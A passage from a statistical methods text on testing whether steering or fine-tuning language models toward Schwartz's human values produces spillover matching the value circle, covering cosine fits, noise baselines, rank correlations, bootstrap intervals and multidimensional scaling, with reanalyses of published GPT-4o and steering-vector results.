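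P(*R*² > *x*) = (1 + *x*/(1 − *x*))^(−3) = (1 − *x*)³.

The average *R*² from noise alone is 0.25, and one random profile in 20 exceeds 0.63. With *n* values in the fit, the exponent is (*n* − 3)/2, so noise is less likely to produce a good fit when there are more values. When the target is left out of the 19 refined values, the average falls to 0.12 and the 5% threshold to 0.33.

Interpersonal psychologists commonly treat an *R*² of 0.70 as adequate and 0.80 as good. They usually work with eight scales, where noise reaches these levels more often than it does with nine values:

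| *R*² exceeds | Chance with nine values | Chance with eight scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| 0.63 | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.70 | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.8% | 1.8% |

For a single edit, both cut-offs are stricter than the usual 5% level, but they become less strict when a researcher tries many edits and reports the best one. With ten independent edits that have no spillover, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.70 is 24%.

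A curve whose peak is fixed fits noise less well. The average *R*² is then 0.125, and noise produces a correlation above 0.58 in the predicted direction 5% of the time. The running example's correlation is 0.83, well above that threshold. For the free-phase fit, researchers can require both an *R*² above 0.63 and a peak within half a step of the target. Noise meets the peak condition about 11% of the time, whatever the *R*², so only about 0.6% of random profiles meet both conditions.

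These figures depend on the errors being independent, and shared test items break that assumption. If neighbouring values share items, their errors will be similar, and noise alone will look smooth around the circle. For example, if the errors of neighbouring values correlate at 0.3 and all other pairs are uncorrelated, the cosine's expected share of the noise variance in a full profile of ten values rises from 22% to 35%. Reshuffling the value labels removes the need for normally distributed errors, but it doesn't correct for this correlation.

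The shifts may not follow a cosine even if noise can't explain them. If an edit raises the four values nearest its target by one amount and lowers the other five by the same amount, the fixed-phase *R*² is 0.83, although the shifts don't change gradually around the circle. Fitting extra harmonics, which are cosines with more than one peak, can help detect such shapes.

### The sinusoidal fit index

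In *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*, Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier studies had judged the wave by eye or by arbitrary rules. They developed and validated a sinusoidal fit index to replace those judgements, which runs from 0 for a perfect wave to 1 for a very poor one.

The index is close to the share of variance that a free-phase cosine leaves unexplained, 1 − *R*². This is apparent from correlations that Zacharopoulos, Hanel and colleagues (2021) published in *The relations between pathological personality traits and human values*. Fitting a cosine to three of their sets of ten correlations gives:

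| Trait | Published index | 1 − *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Separation insecurity | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Compulsive checking | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Callousness | 0.40 | 0.41 |

They count an index below 0.20 as significant, which corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.80. With ten independent, equally noisy correlations, noise alone would produce an index that low 0.4% of the time.

Results with the index are mixed. Hanel and colleagues found adequate to very good fit for two-thirds of the variables in the European Social Survey, which covers many countries. They found very good fit to a circular model of interpersonal problems for all the variables they took from published papers. Their results also suggested possible changes to the order of the values.

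The study of personality found far fewer waves. Among 391 German students, only one of 25 traits, separation insecurity, passed the cut-off. Among 87 British students, responsiveness to rewards, agreeableness and checking passed, according to the text. The table also lists honesty-humility at 0.18, which makes four out of 38 measures, more than noise should produce.

Noise in the correlations could explain many of the failures. With 391 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and many of the correlations in the German sample were hardly larger. Errors of that size can hide a weak but real wave. Callousness correlated at +0.40 with power and −0.23 with benevolence, broadly as the circle predicts, but irregularities among the other values kept it well above the cut-off.

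The index adds little to a cosine regression of an edit's shifts. Like the free-phase *R*², it doesn't depend on where the peak lies, so an edit that does the opposite of what the circle predicts can get a perfect score. It also doesn't depend on amplitude, so a tiny wave can score as well as a large one.

### How certain the height and the peak are

A bootstrap can show how precisely the data determine the amplitude and phase. Researchers draw test items at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. They then recalculate the shifts and refit the curve, and repeat this many times, often 2,000. The middle 95% of the resulting amplitudes is a 95% interval for the amplitude.

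Each resample must keep all nine values, since they make up the circle and are not a sample from a larger set. An item that counts toward two values should be added to both scores each time it is drawn. Each new peak angle should be measured as a deviation from the original peak, between −180 and 180 degrees, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only two degrees apart. Resampling items doesn't measure how much the results would vary between replicate edits, which are independent repetitions with new training data or a new seed.

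Noise pushes the estimated amplitude upward because an amplitude can't be negative. Suppose each shift has a standard error of 0.15, as in the earlier example with three power items. If the true amplitude is zero, the estimate will average about 0.09 and will exceed 0.18 one time in 20. A true amplitude of 0.10 will give an average estimate of about 0.13. The bias matters little for strong patterns. In the running example, subtracting the squared standard errors of *a* and *b* from the squared amplitude, then taking the square root, lowers the amplitude only from 0.45 to 0.44.

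The phase becomes less reliable as the amplitude shrinks. Its standard error in radians is roughly the standard error of *a* or *b* divided by the amplitude. With the same noise, the peak in the running example has a standard error of about 9 degrees, so its distance of 29 degrees from power is unlikely to be chance. If the amplitude were 0.10, the standard error would be about 41 degrees, and the same distance could easily be chance. With no spillover, the fitted curve would still have a peak, but noise would determine its location.

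Psychologists face the same problem with correlations. According to the documentation of circumplex, a software package for the structural summary method, the estimated amplitude in simulations published by Zimmermann and Wright in 2017 was too high by 15.5% on average across conditions and by 135.8% in the worst case. With 50 people and scales that shared no general factor, the average estimate was about 0.15 when the true amplitude was zero, and researchers commonly describe an amplitude of that size as marked. For a weak profile with 100 people, the standard error of the phase was roughly 50 degrees.

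Practically every bootstrap interval for the amplitude excludes zero, so checking for that doesn't help. The stricter rule in circumplex is to report the phase only if the lower end of the amplitude's interval is at least 0.35 interval widths above zero. An interval from 0.30 to 0.60 passes because its lower end is one width above zero, but an interval from 0.04 to 0.24 fails because its lower end is only 0.2 widths above.

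Zimmermann and Wright found that bootstrap intervals for *R*² were accurate only when the true *R*² was below 0.9, so an *R*² of 0.97 is best reported without an interval.

### GPT-4o steered toward ten values

Published results from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, let us apply these methods to real edits. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, an advice column or an online forum. They had GPT-4o write five answers to each question, and about 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. An answer counted toward a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' own scores for that value on a standard questionnaire.

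Language models then rated the same answers on the same six-point scale. To steer GPT-4o, Han, Choi and colleagues added a system prompt that told it which value it held and defined that value. They measured the change in all ten scores, after subtracting the model's average rating each time. Steering toward power produced these shifts:

| Value | Steps from power | Value shift |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | +0.55 |
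| Achievement | 1 | +0.49 |
| Security | 1 | +0.47 |
| Hedonism | 2 | −0.18 |
| Conformity | 2 | +0.30 |
| Stimulation | 3 | −0.19 |
| Tradition | 3 | −0.35 |
| Self-direction | 4 | −0.28 |
| Benevolence | 4 | −0.86 |
| Universalism | 5 | −1.10 |

A cosine is a good fit to the shifts in the nine values other than power. The fixed-phase slope is 0.72, with *r* = 0.91 and *R*² = 0.83. Freeing the phase moves the peak by less than one degree and leaves *R*² at 0.83. The curve predicts a rise of 0.62 for power, close to the actual 0.55. With Schwartz's original spacing, the free-phase *R*² drops to 0.70 and the peak moves to 11 degrees from power, which still meets both conditions. These results match the circle's prediction, although a two-block pattern could produce the same *R*².

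Most of the other edits give much weaker results. The last column of the table below shows the free-phase fit repeated after column centring with the targets left out.

| Target | Fixed-phase *r* | Free-phase *R*² | Distance of peak from target | Free-phase *R*² after column centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.10 | 0.23 | 76° | 0.72 |
| Stimulation | 0.36 | 0.28 | 43° | 0.24 |
| Hedonism | 0.76 | 0.66 | 19° | 0.74 |
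| Achievement | 0.21 | 0.09 | 41° | 0.00 |
| Power | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1° | 0.83 |
| Security | 0.03 | 0.23 | 86° | 0.48 |
| Conformity | 0.42 | 0.22 | 24° | 0.49 |
| Tradition | 0.42 | 0.43 | 47° | 0.42 |
| Benevolence | 0.42 | 0.35 | 41° | 0.46 |
| Universalism | 0.35 | 0.18 | 30° | 0.53 |

Before column centring, only the power and hedonism edits have a free-phase *R*² above the 5% threshold of 0.63, and hedonism's peak narrowly fails the half-step rule. The other eight edits average 0.25, which is the average expected from noise alone.

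Part of the problem is that some values moved in the same direction under most edits. Security rose by an average of 0.39 when GPT-4o was steered toward other values, while benevolence fell by 0.35. Column centring raises the average *R*² of the eight weaker edits to 0.42 and brings self-direction above the threshold. But a better fit doesn't always mean better support for the circle. After centring, the curve for security explains 48% of the variation but peaks 94 degrees from security.

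All ten fixed-phase correlations in the uncentred fits are positive, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if each edit had an independent, even chance of either sign. But the edits share the same starting scores, so they aren't fully independent, and the same answers often count toward several values. For example, one answer about height and physical attractiveness correlated with power at 0.48 and with achievement and hedonism at 0.38 each, enough to count toward all three. Among pairs of values that correlated with the same answer in the same direction, 62% were neighbours on the circle. This overlap can make the scores of neighbouring values rise together, but it can't explain the large fall in universalism under steering toward power, because an answer that counted toward both values would move both scores the same way.

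Han, Choi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that GPT-4o behaved as they expected. They based it on 11 selected pairs of values, such as power with universalism and conformity with security. All 11 moved in the predicted direction, whichever of the two values was the target. But ten values form 45 pairs, and the other 34 include some of the clearest failures:

- **Opposites rose together.** Steering toward security raised self-direction by 0.84, more than it raised security itself (0.56). Steering toward self-direction also raised security, by 0.39.
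- **A neighbour fell.** Steering toward tradition lowered benevolence by 0.75.
- **A distant value rose most.** Steering toward benevolence raised security, three steps away, by 1.08, while benevolence rose by only 0.11.

Han, Choi and colleagues take the last result as a sign that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. A ceiling effect may also explain it, because benevolence already scored highest of the values in all three dated versions of GPT-4o they tested without steering.

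Even a complete check of whether neighbours rose and opposites fell would have looked favourable. Neighbours of the target rose in 17 of 20 cases, and opposites fell in 8 of 10. But such a check leaves out the sizes of the shifts and the values in between. The fits are poor mainly because the sizes are uneven and the values in between often move as much as the neighbours do.

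## Correlating shifts with theoretical distances

Correlating the shifts in all nine values with each value's distance from the target includes the values in between, and the same calculation works for a single edit or a whole shift matrix.

### Shifts against distance for one edit

If the circle holds, shifts should fall as the step distance from the target grows, so the correlation between the two should be strongly negative. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which replaces every number with its rank and then calculates an ordinary Pearson correlation on the ranks. Tied numbers share the average of the ranks they occupy. For the running example, with 1 as the lowest rank:

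| Value | Steps from power | Rank of distance | Value shift | Rank of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 9 |
| Security | 1 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 7 |
| Hedonism | 2 | 3.5 | +0.3 | 8 |
| Conformity | 2 | 3.5 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 5.5 | +0.1 | 6 |
| Tradition | 3 | 5.5 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 7.5 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Universalism | 5 | 9 | −0.4 | 2 |

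Both sets of ranks average 5. The products of their deviations from 5 add up to −48.5, and the squared deviations add up to 58 for the distances and 59.5 for the shifts. This gives ρ = −48.5/√(58 × 59.5) = −0.83.

The Pearson correlation on the original numbers is also −0.83 with step distance, and it is +0.83 with the cosine of the angular distance. The sign changes because the cosine increases as distance decreases. The correlation with the cosine is the same as the fixed-phase correlation from the cosine fit, so a study that reports both is repeating one result.

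The coefficients diverge when one shift is much larger than the rest. If achievement had risen by 2.0 instead of 0.5, ρ would stay at −0.83 because achievement would still rank highest, but the Pearson correlation with the cosine would drop to 0.70. For comparing brain activity with model predictions, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations, because it is questionable to assume a linear relationship unless the model also describes how the measuring instrument distorts the signal. That argument applies to a six-point questionnaire, where a shift near the end of the scale may mean more than the same shift in the middle. However, ρ doesn't distinguish a smooth decline from a profile that stays nearly flat and then drops sharply at the opposite value, as long as the order is the same.

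The choice between step distance and its cosine matters much less. Step distance predicts the same drop at every step, whereas the cosine drops by 0.19 over the first step and 0.62 over the third. Spearman's ρ has the same size for both, because taking the cosine of the distances only reverses their order. Pearson's r can differ, but the two predictions correlate at −0.99 over the nine values, so a finding that appears with only one of them is too fragile to rely on.

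### Ties and the lost direction

Ten values allow only five nonzero distances, so eight of the nine unedited values share their distance from the edited value with another. The circle doesn't predict which value in such a pair should shift more, but real shifts nearly always differ, and this keeps Spearman's ρ from reaching −1. If all nine shifts differ and fall with distance as predicted, ρ is −0.98.

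This loss is trivial when testing one theory but can distort a comparison between theories that predict different numbers of ties. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A for such comparisons. It is the number of pairs in the predicted order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. The nine values in the running example form 36 pairs. The value nearer to power shifted further upward in 27 pairs and less far in 4, and the other 5 pairs are tied on distance or shift, so τ_A is (27 − 4)/36 = 0.64. A cruder theory, which predicts only that the four values nearest power will end up above the other five, gets 0.47. The two theories' Spearman correlations are 0.83 and 0.74, which makes the gap between them look smaller.

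Longer lists of values produce fewer ties, since 20 values around the circle have ten distinct distances. But narrower values can be harder to measure. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, report that the revised questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 refined values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

A more serious limitation is that distance doesn't include direction around the circle. Achievement and security are both one step from power, so the calculation treats them as interchangeable. In the running example, the fitted curve peaks 29 degrees from power, toward achievement. Swapping each value's shift with that of the value equally far from power on the other side would move the peak to the security side without changing the correlation.

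An edit can therefore score well on this test while acting on the wrong value. If an edit toward power produced a perfect cosine that peaked at achievement, its nine shifts would still correlate at 0.77 with the cosines predicted for power. Only a fit that leaves the phase free would show that the peak is at the wrong value.

### From one edit to a whole matrix

Researchers test several edits at once by comparing the shift matrix with a theory matrix, which contains the circle's prediction for every pair of values. Each entry in the theory matrix is either the step distance between the edited value and the measured value or the cosine of the angle between them. With ten edits and ten measured values, excluding each edited value's own shift leaves 90 pairs of numbers to correlate.

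The feedback experiment by Maio and colleagues used four groups of values at 90-degree intervals, so the theory matrix has −1 for opposing groups and 0 for unrelated ones. The four shifts in opposing groups were −1.76, −2.49, −2.17 and −2.60, and the eight shifts in unrelated groups lay between −0.59 and +0.38. The Pearson correlation across these 12 entries is 0.95. Every opposing group fell further than every unrelated one, but Spearman's ρ is only 0.82, the highest value it can reach with so many ties in the theory matrix.

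Pooling all the entries gives strong edits more influence than weak ones, and it can hide large differences between edits. In the GPT-4o results of Han, Choi and colleagues, the correlations for single edits averaged 0.40 but ranged from 0.03 to 0.91. A single correlation for the whole matrix would not show that range, so a report should also give the correlation for each edit.

Psychologists have made the same comparison with people's answers. Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)*, calculated rank correlations between the theoretical distances and the answers of a representative sample of 1,896 people in Germany. They also analysed the answers using multidimensional scaling and factor analysis of both raw and centred scores. The ten values fitted on a plane, but their arrangement depended on the technique,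 and none of the analyses confirmed Schwartz's circle.

That result affects how to interpret a weak correlation in a language model. If people's answers to a questionnaire don't reproduce the circle, edits scored on the same questionnaire are unlikely to. Correlating human answers to the same items with the theory matrix would show how much of the weakness comes from the questionnaire.

A theory matrix can also come from correlations between traits in people. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) edited three models toward 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, and measured how each edit changed the other traits. For one of their predictions, they matched each trait with its nearest counterpart in human personality research and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 supply the known correlation between every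 two counterparts. Across 1,909 shifts after fine-tuning, these human correlations predicted the measured changes at ρ = 0.32, and at ρ = 0.41 for the 58 shifts between traits that correlate most strongly in people.

A correlation between shifts and theoretical distances should be compared with the highest correlation any single matrix could achieve. The three models' shifts correlated with one another at about 0.69, so they shared roughly 69% of their variance. A single prediction for all three models could therefore reach a correlation of at most about √0.69 = 0.83. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 15% of the predictable variance (0.32² = 0.10, out of 0.69), though Hunter and colleagues describe it as roughly half the predictable signal.

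### Whether steering vectors form the circle

*Steering Geometry* is the most thorough use of theory matrices on Schwartz's values so far. It tests the circle on both the activation vectors and their effects on a model's answers. Abootorabi and colleagues collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. They used 200 questions for each of their 20 values, with neighboring values 18 degrees apart on the circle.

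They compared seven ways of finding a vector. Four of them start from the difference between the model's internal activations for the two answers:

- CAA averages this difference over many questions.
- SAS does the same after a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active features, has separated out the features that belong to the value.
- SphericalSteer rotates activations toward CAA's direction instead of adding a vector.
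- ODESteer moves activations in small steps toward the region that a classifier associates with the value.

The other three methods start from the desired output. OPT adjusts a vector until the desired answer becomes likely and the other unlikely. BiPO trains a vector on preferences between the two answers, so that reversing the vector's sign reverses the preference. COLD-Steer estimates how one step of training on the desired answers would change the activations.

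To compare all seven methods in the same way, Abootorabi and colleagues represented each value by the average change each method caused in the model's activations. They subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. Then they correlated the 190 similarities with a theory matrix whose entries are cos(*k* × 18°), where *k* is the step distance. The table gives Spearman's ρ, with the unedited activations for value-expressing answers as a baseline.

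| Method | Starts from | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activation differences | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| CAA | Activation differences | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| No steering | – | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| BiPO | Output | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
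| OPT | Output | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

Pearson correlations are nearly the same (0.51 for SAS on the base model). The best result accounts for about a quarter of the variance in similarity between vectors, so most of the variance has some other source. The p-values, which go below 10⁻¹³, are calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although each vector is in 19 of them.

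The gap between the two groups is large and appears in all three models, but it rests on fewer independent results than it appears to from the table. SphericalSteer uses CAA's direction, so the two are expected to agree, and ODESteer is only slightly ahead of the untouched activations. A separate comparison of models also lists CAA on Llama 3.1-8B at 0.37 instead of 0.50, with no explanation. Since the same method on the same model can differ by 0.13, a difference of 0.05 or 0.10 between two methods is weak evidence that they differ.

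Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that methods optimised on outputs find shortcuts that produce the right answers without capturing what a value means. They support this by saying that these methods strengthen the target value about as well as the others do. That is roughly true on the base version of Qwen, where the output-based methods raised the share of value-expressing answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points and the others raised it by 9.4 to 11.7. But on Llama, the output-based methods gained 6.0 to 7.5 points, while CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS gained 17.6 to 19.9. Weak vectors might correlate poorly with the circle simply because they contain a larger share of noise. ODESteer is a partial counterexample, since it gained only 6.6 points on Llama and still reached a correlation of 0.31.

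For CAA, the correlation grew with model size. It rose from 0.25 in the smallest of four Qwen3.5 models (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the largest (9 billion), and from 0.13 to 0.41 across three Gemma-3 models. Size isn't the only influence, because Gemma-4-31B had a lower correlation (0.38) than a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters.

The correlation doesn't seem to depend on the particular questions or their wording. On the base version of Qwen, CAA's correlation was 0.46 with the original questions, 0.44 with a new set that didn't overlap with them, and 0.46 after another model had paraphrased every question and answer.

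The last check matters most for testing the circle, because arguments labelled with several values can by themselves make those values' vectors similar. When Abootorabi and colleagues prioritized arguments with a single label, CAA's correlation dropped to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama, and SAS's dropped from 0.51 to 0.31 on Qwen. The output-based methods stayed close to zero, so the two groups of methods still differed.

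They point out that the baseline without steering dropped too, from 0.22 to 0.12, and suggest that the new mix of arguments is partly responsible. But shared arguments would also inflate the baseline, so its drop fits either explanation. Only about half of the arguments in this check had a single label, because some values had too few single-label arguments. If overlap is the cause, removing the remaining overlap could lower the correlations further.

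### Whether the effects follow the circle

Similar vectors need not have similar effects, so Abootorabi and colleagues also measured behaviour. Their transfer matrix records how much each of the 20 edits shifted the values other than its target. They centred the matrix by row and column, then compared it with the theory matrix using several measures.

Their main measure, Continuous Transfer Fidelity, multiplies each centred shift by the cosine the circle predicts for it and averages the products over all 380 entries. A rise near the target and a fall opposite it both add to the score. The formula gives 0.17 for the nine shifts in the running example, with row centring only. Doubling every shift would double the score to 0.34 but leave the correlation at 0.83. The score therefore depends on both how well the shifts match the circle and how strong they are. Methods based on activation differences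 scored clearly higher than the output-based ones, which clustered near zero, but on Llama three of the four also had much stronger effects on their targets.

A second measure, Bin-wise Monotonic Decay, removes the influence of strength. It sorts the 380 entries by step distance into ten bins, with 40 entries in each except the last, which has 20. It then averages each bin and calculates Spearman's ρ between the ten averages and distance, reversing the sign so that a steady decline scores 1. On Qwen, the methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the output-based methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the methods based on activation differences scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the output-based methods scored below zero.

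A score of 0.99 shows near-perfect agreement between the circle and the averages, but not necessarily between the circle and the individual entries. Averaging 40 entries shrinks their random scatter by a factor of √40, or about six. Suppose distance explains just 4% of the variance among individual entries, a correlation of 0.20. If the scatter is independent, the ten averages will typically correlate with their predicted cosines at nearly 0.8. The circle could then describe the average effect at each distance well and still be almost useless for predicting how an edit toward one value affects another.

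Data from human conversations show how wide the gap can be. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, had a language model rate the ten values that 18 people expressed in 5,869 stretches of chat, and correlated the ratings for all 45 pairs of values. The average correlation fell at every distance:

| Steps apart | Pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 10 | +0.10 |
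| 3 | 10 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.19 |

The correlation with distance (ρ) is exactly −1 across these five averages but only −0.55 across the 45 pairs, because individual pairs differ a great deal from the average for their distance. Tradition and conformity, for instance, correlate at 0.61, more than twice the average for neighbouring values.

With only ten averages, chance can also play a large part in the score. If distance had no effect, the score would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√9 = 0.33. The gap on Qwen between the lowest score in one group (0.33) and the highest in the other (0.20) is far too small to matter, although Abootorabi and colleagues stress that the two groups don't overlap. Unless the negative scores on Llama are strongly negative, chance is a simpler explanation for them than transfer that systematically favours opposing values,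 which is how Abootorabi and colleagues interpret them.

### Which property predicts transfer

Abootorabi and colleagues then ask what makes a method's effects spread to other values as the circle predicts. Across seven methods on two models, the transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how closely a method's vectors matched the theory matrix, and 0.78 with how much the method strengthened its targets. They call the match with the theory matrix the stronger predictor.

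Fourteen observations are too few to support that ranking. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.56 to 0.95 for the first correlation and 0.43 to 0.93 for the second. They aren't independent, because each method appears twice and SphericalSteer uses the direction from CAA.

The two predictors are hard to separate. Their rank correlation is 0.82 in the published figures for the 14 combinations, so methods that match the circle well also tend to strengthen their targets most. A standard test for comparing two correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.5. The gap between the predictors was larger, at 0.18, on a second transfer score based on the groups of values instead of the smooth circle, but it comes from the same 14 observations.

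A better design would vary one property while holding the other fixed. For example, researchers could adjust the strength of each vector until all the methods improve their targets equally, then compare the spillover.

### When spillover runs mostly one way

A theory matrix based on the circle is symmetric, because the distance from power to universalism is the same as the distance from universalism to power. But edits can have asymmetric effects. An edit toward power might lower universalism by 0.4 while an edit toward universalism lowers power by only 0.1. The circle predicts the same shift for both, whatever angles are chosen. This asymmetry is visible only in the shifts, not in comparisons between vectors, because cosine similarity is also symmetric.

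Asymmetry puts a ceiling on the correlation with any symmetric theory matrix. Let *c* be the correlation between each shift and its mirror image, meaning the shift in A after an edit toward B compared with the shift in B after an edit toward A. A symmetric matrix has one number for both, so the best it can do is match their average. The average of the two has (1 + *c*)/2 times the variance of a single shift, and the highest possible correlation is therefore

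√((1 + *c*)/2).

If mirrored shifts are equal, the ceiling is 1. If they are unrelated, it is 0.71.

Hunter and colleagues measured how well mirrored shifts predict one another for their 24 traits. They left out near-zero mirrored effects on traits that were already close to the end of the scale, since such traits can move in only one direction. The correlation between mirrored shifts was ρ = 0.56 after reinforcement learning that rewarded the target trait, but only 0.18 after fine-tuning on 50 examples of the trait. Using these figures as rough values for *c* gives ceilings of 0.88 and 0.77 on a symmetric theory's correlation with the shifts. So even in the fine-tuned models, asymmetry alone can't explain a correlation as low as the 0.32 for human personality.

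Part of the asymmetry may come from how each value tends to shift regardless of which value is edited. If universalism falls after every edit while power doesn't change, the matrix will look asymmetric even though no two values have a special relationship. Hunter and colleagues found strong effects of this kind. When they predicted each trait's change after fine-tuning from its average change under all the other edits, they got ρ = 0.58, far better than with either the mirrored shifts or the human correlations. Their symmetry check used shifts without column centring, so it counts these general changes as asymmetry.

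The same caution applies to GPT-4o, where steering toward security raised self-direction by 0.84 but steering toward self-direction raised security by only 0.39. Security rose by that much on average under the other edits too, so column centring reduces the smaller shift to about zero. Researchers should therefore calculate *c* after two-way centring and report it with the correlation with the theory matrix. Averaging each shift with the one from the reverse edit first would usually raise that correlation, but only by discarding the evidence of asymmetry.

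Noise also lowers *c*, and Hunter and colleagues trained each edit only once. But the fine-tuning results for two of the models predicted those for the third at ρ = 0.71, so noise can't be the main reason for a figure of 0.18. The models were all trained on the same examples, so the examples may be a cause. Fifty answers written to show spitefulness may also show a particular style of reasoning, while answers written to show that style need not be spiteful.

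## Mapping shift profiles with multidimensional scaling

Correlating the shifts with theoretical distances tests an order that the researcher supplies. Multidimensional scaling instead maps the values from the shifts alone, and the researcher then checks whether the values lie in Schwartz's order. Most published maps of the circle of human values come from this method. It can reveal an arrangement that nobody predicted, but it also tends to produce round maps from data with no circular structure.

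### From a shift matrix to a map

The method turns a shift matrix, with one row per edit and one column per value, into a map in four steps:

1. Correlate every pair of columns. Two values correlate highly if the edits that raise one also raise the other.
2. Turn each correlation *r* into a distance, *d* = √(2(1 − *r*)). The distance is 0 when *r* is 1, 1.41 when *r* is 0 and 2 when *r* is −1.
3. Place the values on a plane so that the distances between the points match these distances as closely as possible.
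4. Measure the remaining mismatch, called stress.

If *m* is the distance between two values on the map, a common definition, summed over all pairs, is

stress = √(Σ(*d* − *m*)² / Σ*d*²).

A stress of zero means a perfect match. The statistician Joseph Kruskal, who introduced stress in 1964, called 0.05 good, 0.10 fair and 0.20 poor. Many programs use an ordinal version of multidimensional scaling, which fits only the order of the distances, so low stress is easier to reach.

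The feedback experiment by Maio and colleagues provides a small matrix of real data. Across its four feedback conditions, changes in openness and conservation correlate at −0.98, and changes in self-enhancement and self-transcendence at −0.99. The other four pairs, which are neighbours on the circle, correlate between −0.19 and +0.25. Opposing groups are therefore about 2 apart and neighbouring groups 1.22 to 1.54 apart, which is close to a square with diagonals of 2 and sides of 1.41. If a rise in any group had lowered the other three equally, all six correlations would have been −0.33. The groups would then have been equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron, which a flat map cannot show.

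Classical scaling, the oldest version of the method, finds the coordinates with a formula instead of a search. It first centres the squared distances in both directions:

*b*ᵢⱼ = −½(*d*ᵢⱼ² − row mean − column mean + overall mean).

With the distances defined above, this amounts to two-way centring of the correlations. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of the table of *b*'s. These are lists of numbers that the table only stretches when it multiplies them, and the stretch factors are the eigenvalues, λ. If *v* and *w* are the eigenvectors with the two largest eigenvalues, each scaled to length 1, the coordinates of value *i* are

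*x*ᵢ = √λ₁ × *v*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ = √λ₂ × *w*ᵢ.

The sum of these two eigenvalues, divided by the sum of all of them, is the share of the variance that the map captures.

If the correlation between any two values equals the cosine of the angle between them, the map is an exact circle. The reason is the identity

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ.

If ten values are evenly spaced and a shift matrix follows the predicted cosines perfectly, the correlation between two values' shift profiles is the cosine of the angle between them. Each row of correlations then sums to zero, so centring changes nothing. The cosines and the sines of the ten angles are eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 5, and all other eigenvalues are zero. Scaling therefore places each value at its own angle on a circle of radius 1, with coordinates (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ).

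The circle can be present even when the map captures a low share of the variance, because noise can weaken the correlations without changing the shape. If noise halves every correlation between different values, the ten values still form a perfect circle, but the map captures 63% of the variance instead of 100%.

### Maps of values and maps of edits

Correlating the columns gives a map of values, where values are close if they respond alike to the edits. Correlating the rows gives a map of edits, where edits are close if they produce similar shift profiles. The two maps agree if spillover is symmetric. Otherwise they can differ, so researchers should state which one they show.

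The map of values and the map of edits also need different centring. Correlating columns removes each value's average shift but not each edit's, which can raise all the correlations between values, so researchers should centre the rows before they map values. Correlating rows removes each edit's average shift but not each value's, which can make all the edits look alike, so they should centre the columns before they map edits.

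Researchers also need to take care with the shift in the value that an edit targets. When correlating power with universalism, for example, they can leave out the edits toward either one. In a perfect cosine matrix with ten edits, this lowers the correlation between neighbours from 0.81 to 0.69 and between values two steps apart from 0.31 to 0.19. The correlations still fall with every step, so ordinal scaling produces the same circle.

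This leaves only eight rows for each pair. Even when two values are unrelated, their correlation across eight rows varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.38. A map from ten edits is therefore very noisy unless the researchers average several replicate edits for each target.

### Three edits always give a circle

Suppose a researcher makes only three edits and maps the ten values. The table below lists the values by their angle on the resulting map. The shifts are the first 30 digits of *e* (2.718…), with three digits for each value in the usual order.

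| Value | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Angle on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4° |
| Security | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11° |
| Achievement | 8 | 4 | 5 | 16° |
| Self-direction | 2 | 7 | 1 | 141° |
| Hedonism | 1 | 8 | 2 | 158° |
| Universalism | 1 | 3 | 5 | 240° |
| Tradition | 0 | 2 | 8 | 256° |
| Conformity | 5 | 3 | 6 | 311° |
| Stimulation | 8 | 2 | 8 | 330° |
| Benevolence | 7 | 4 | 7 | 330° |

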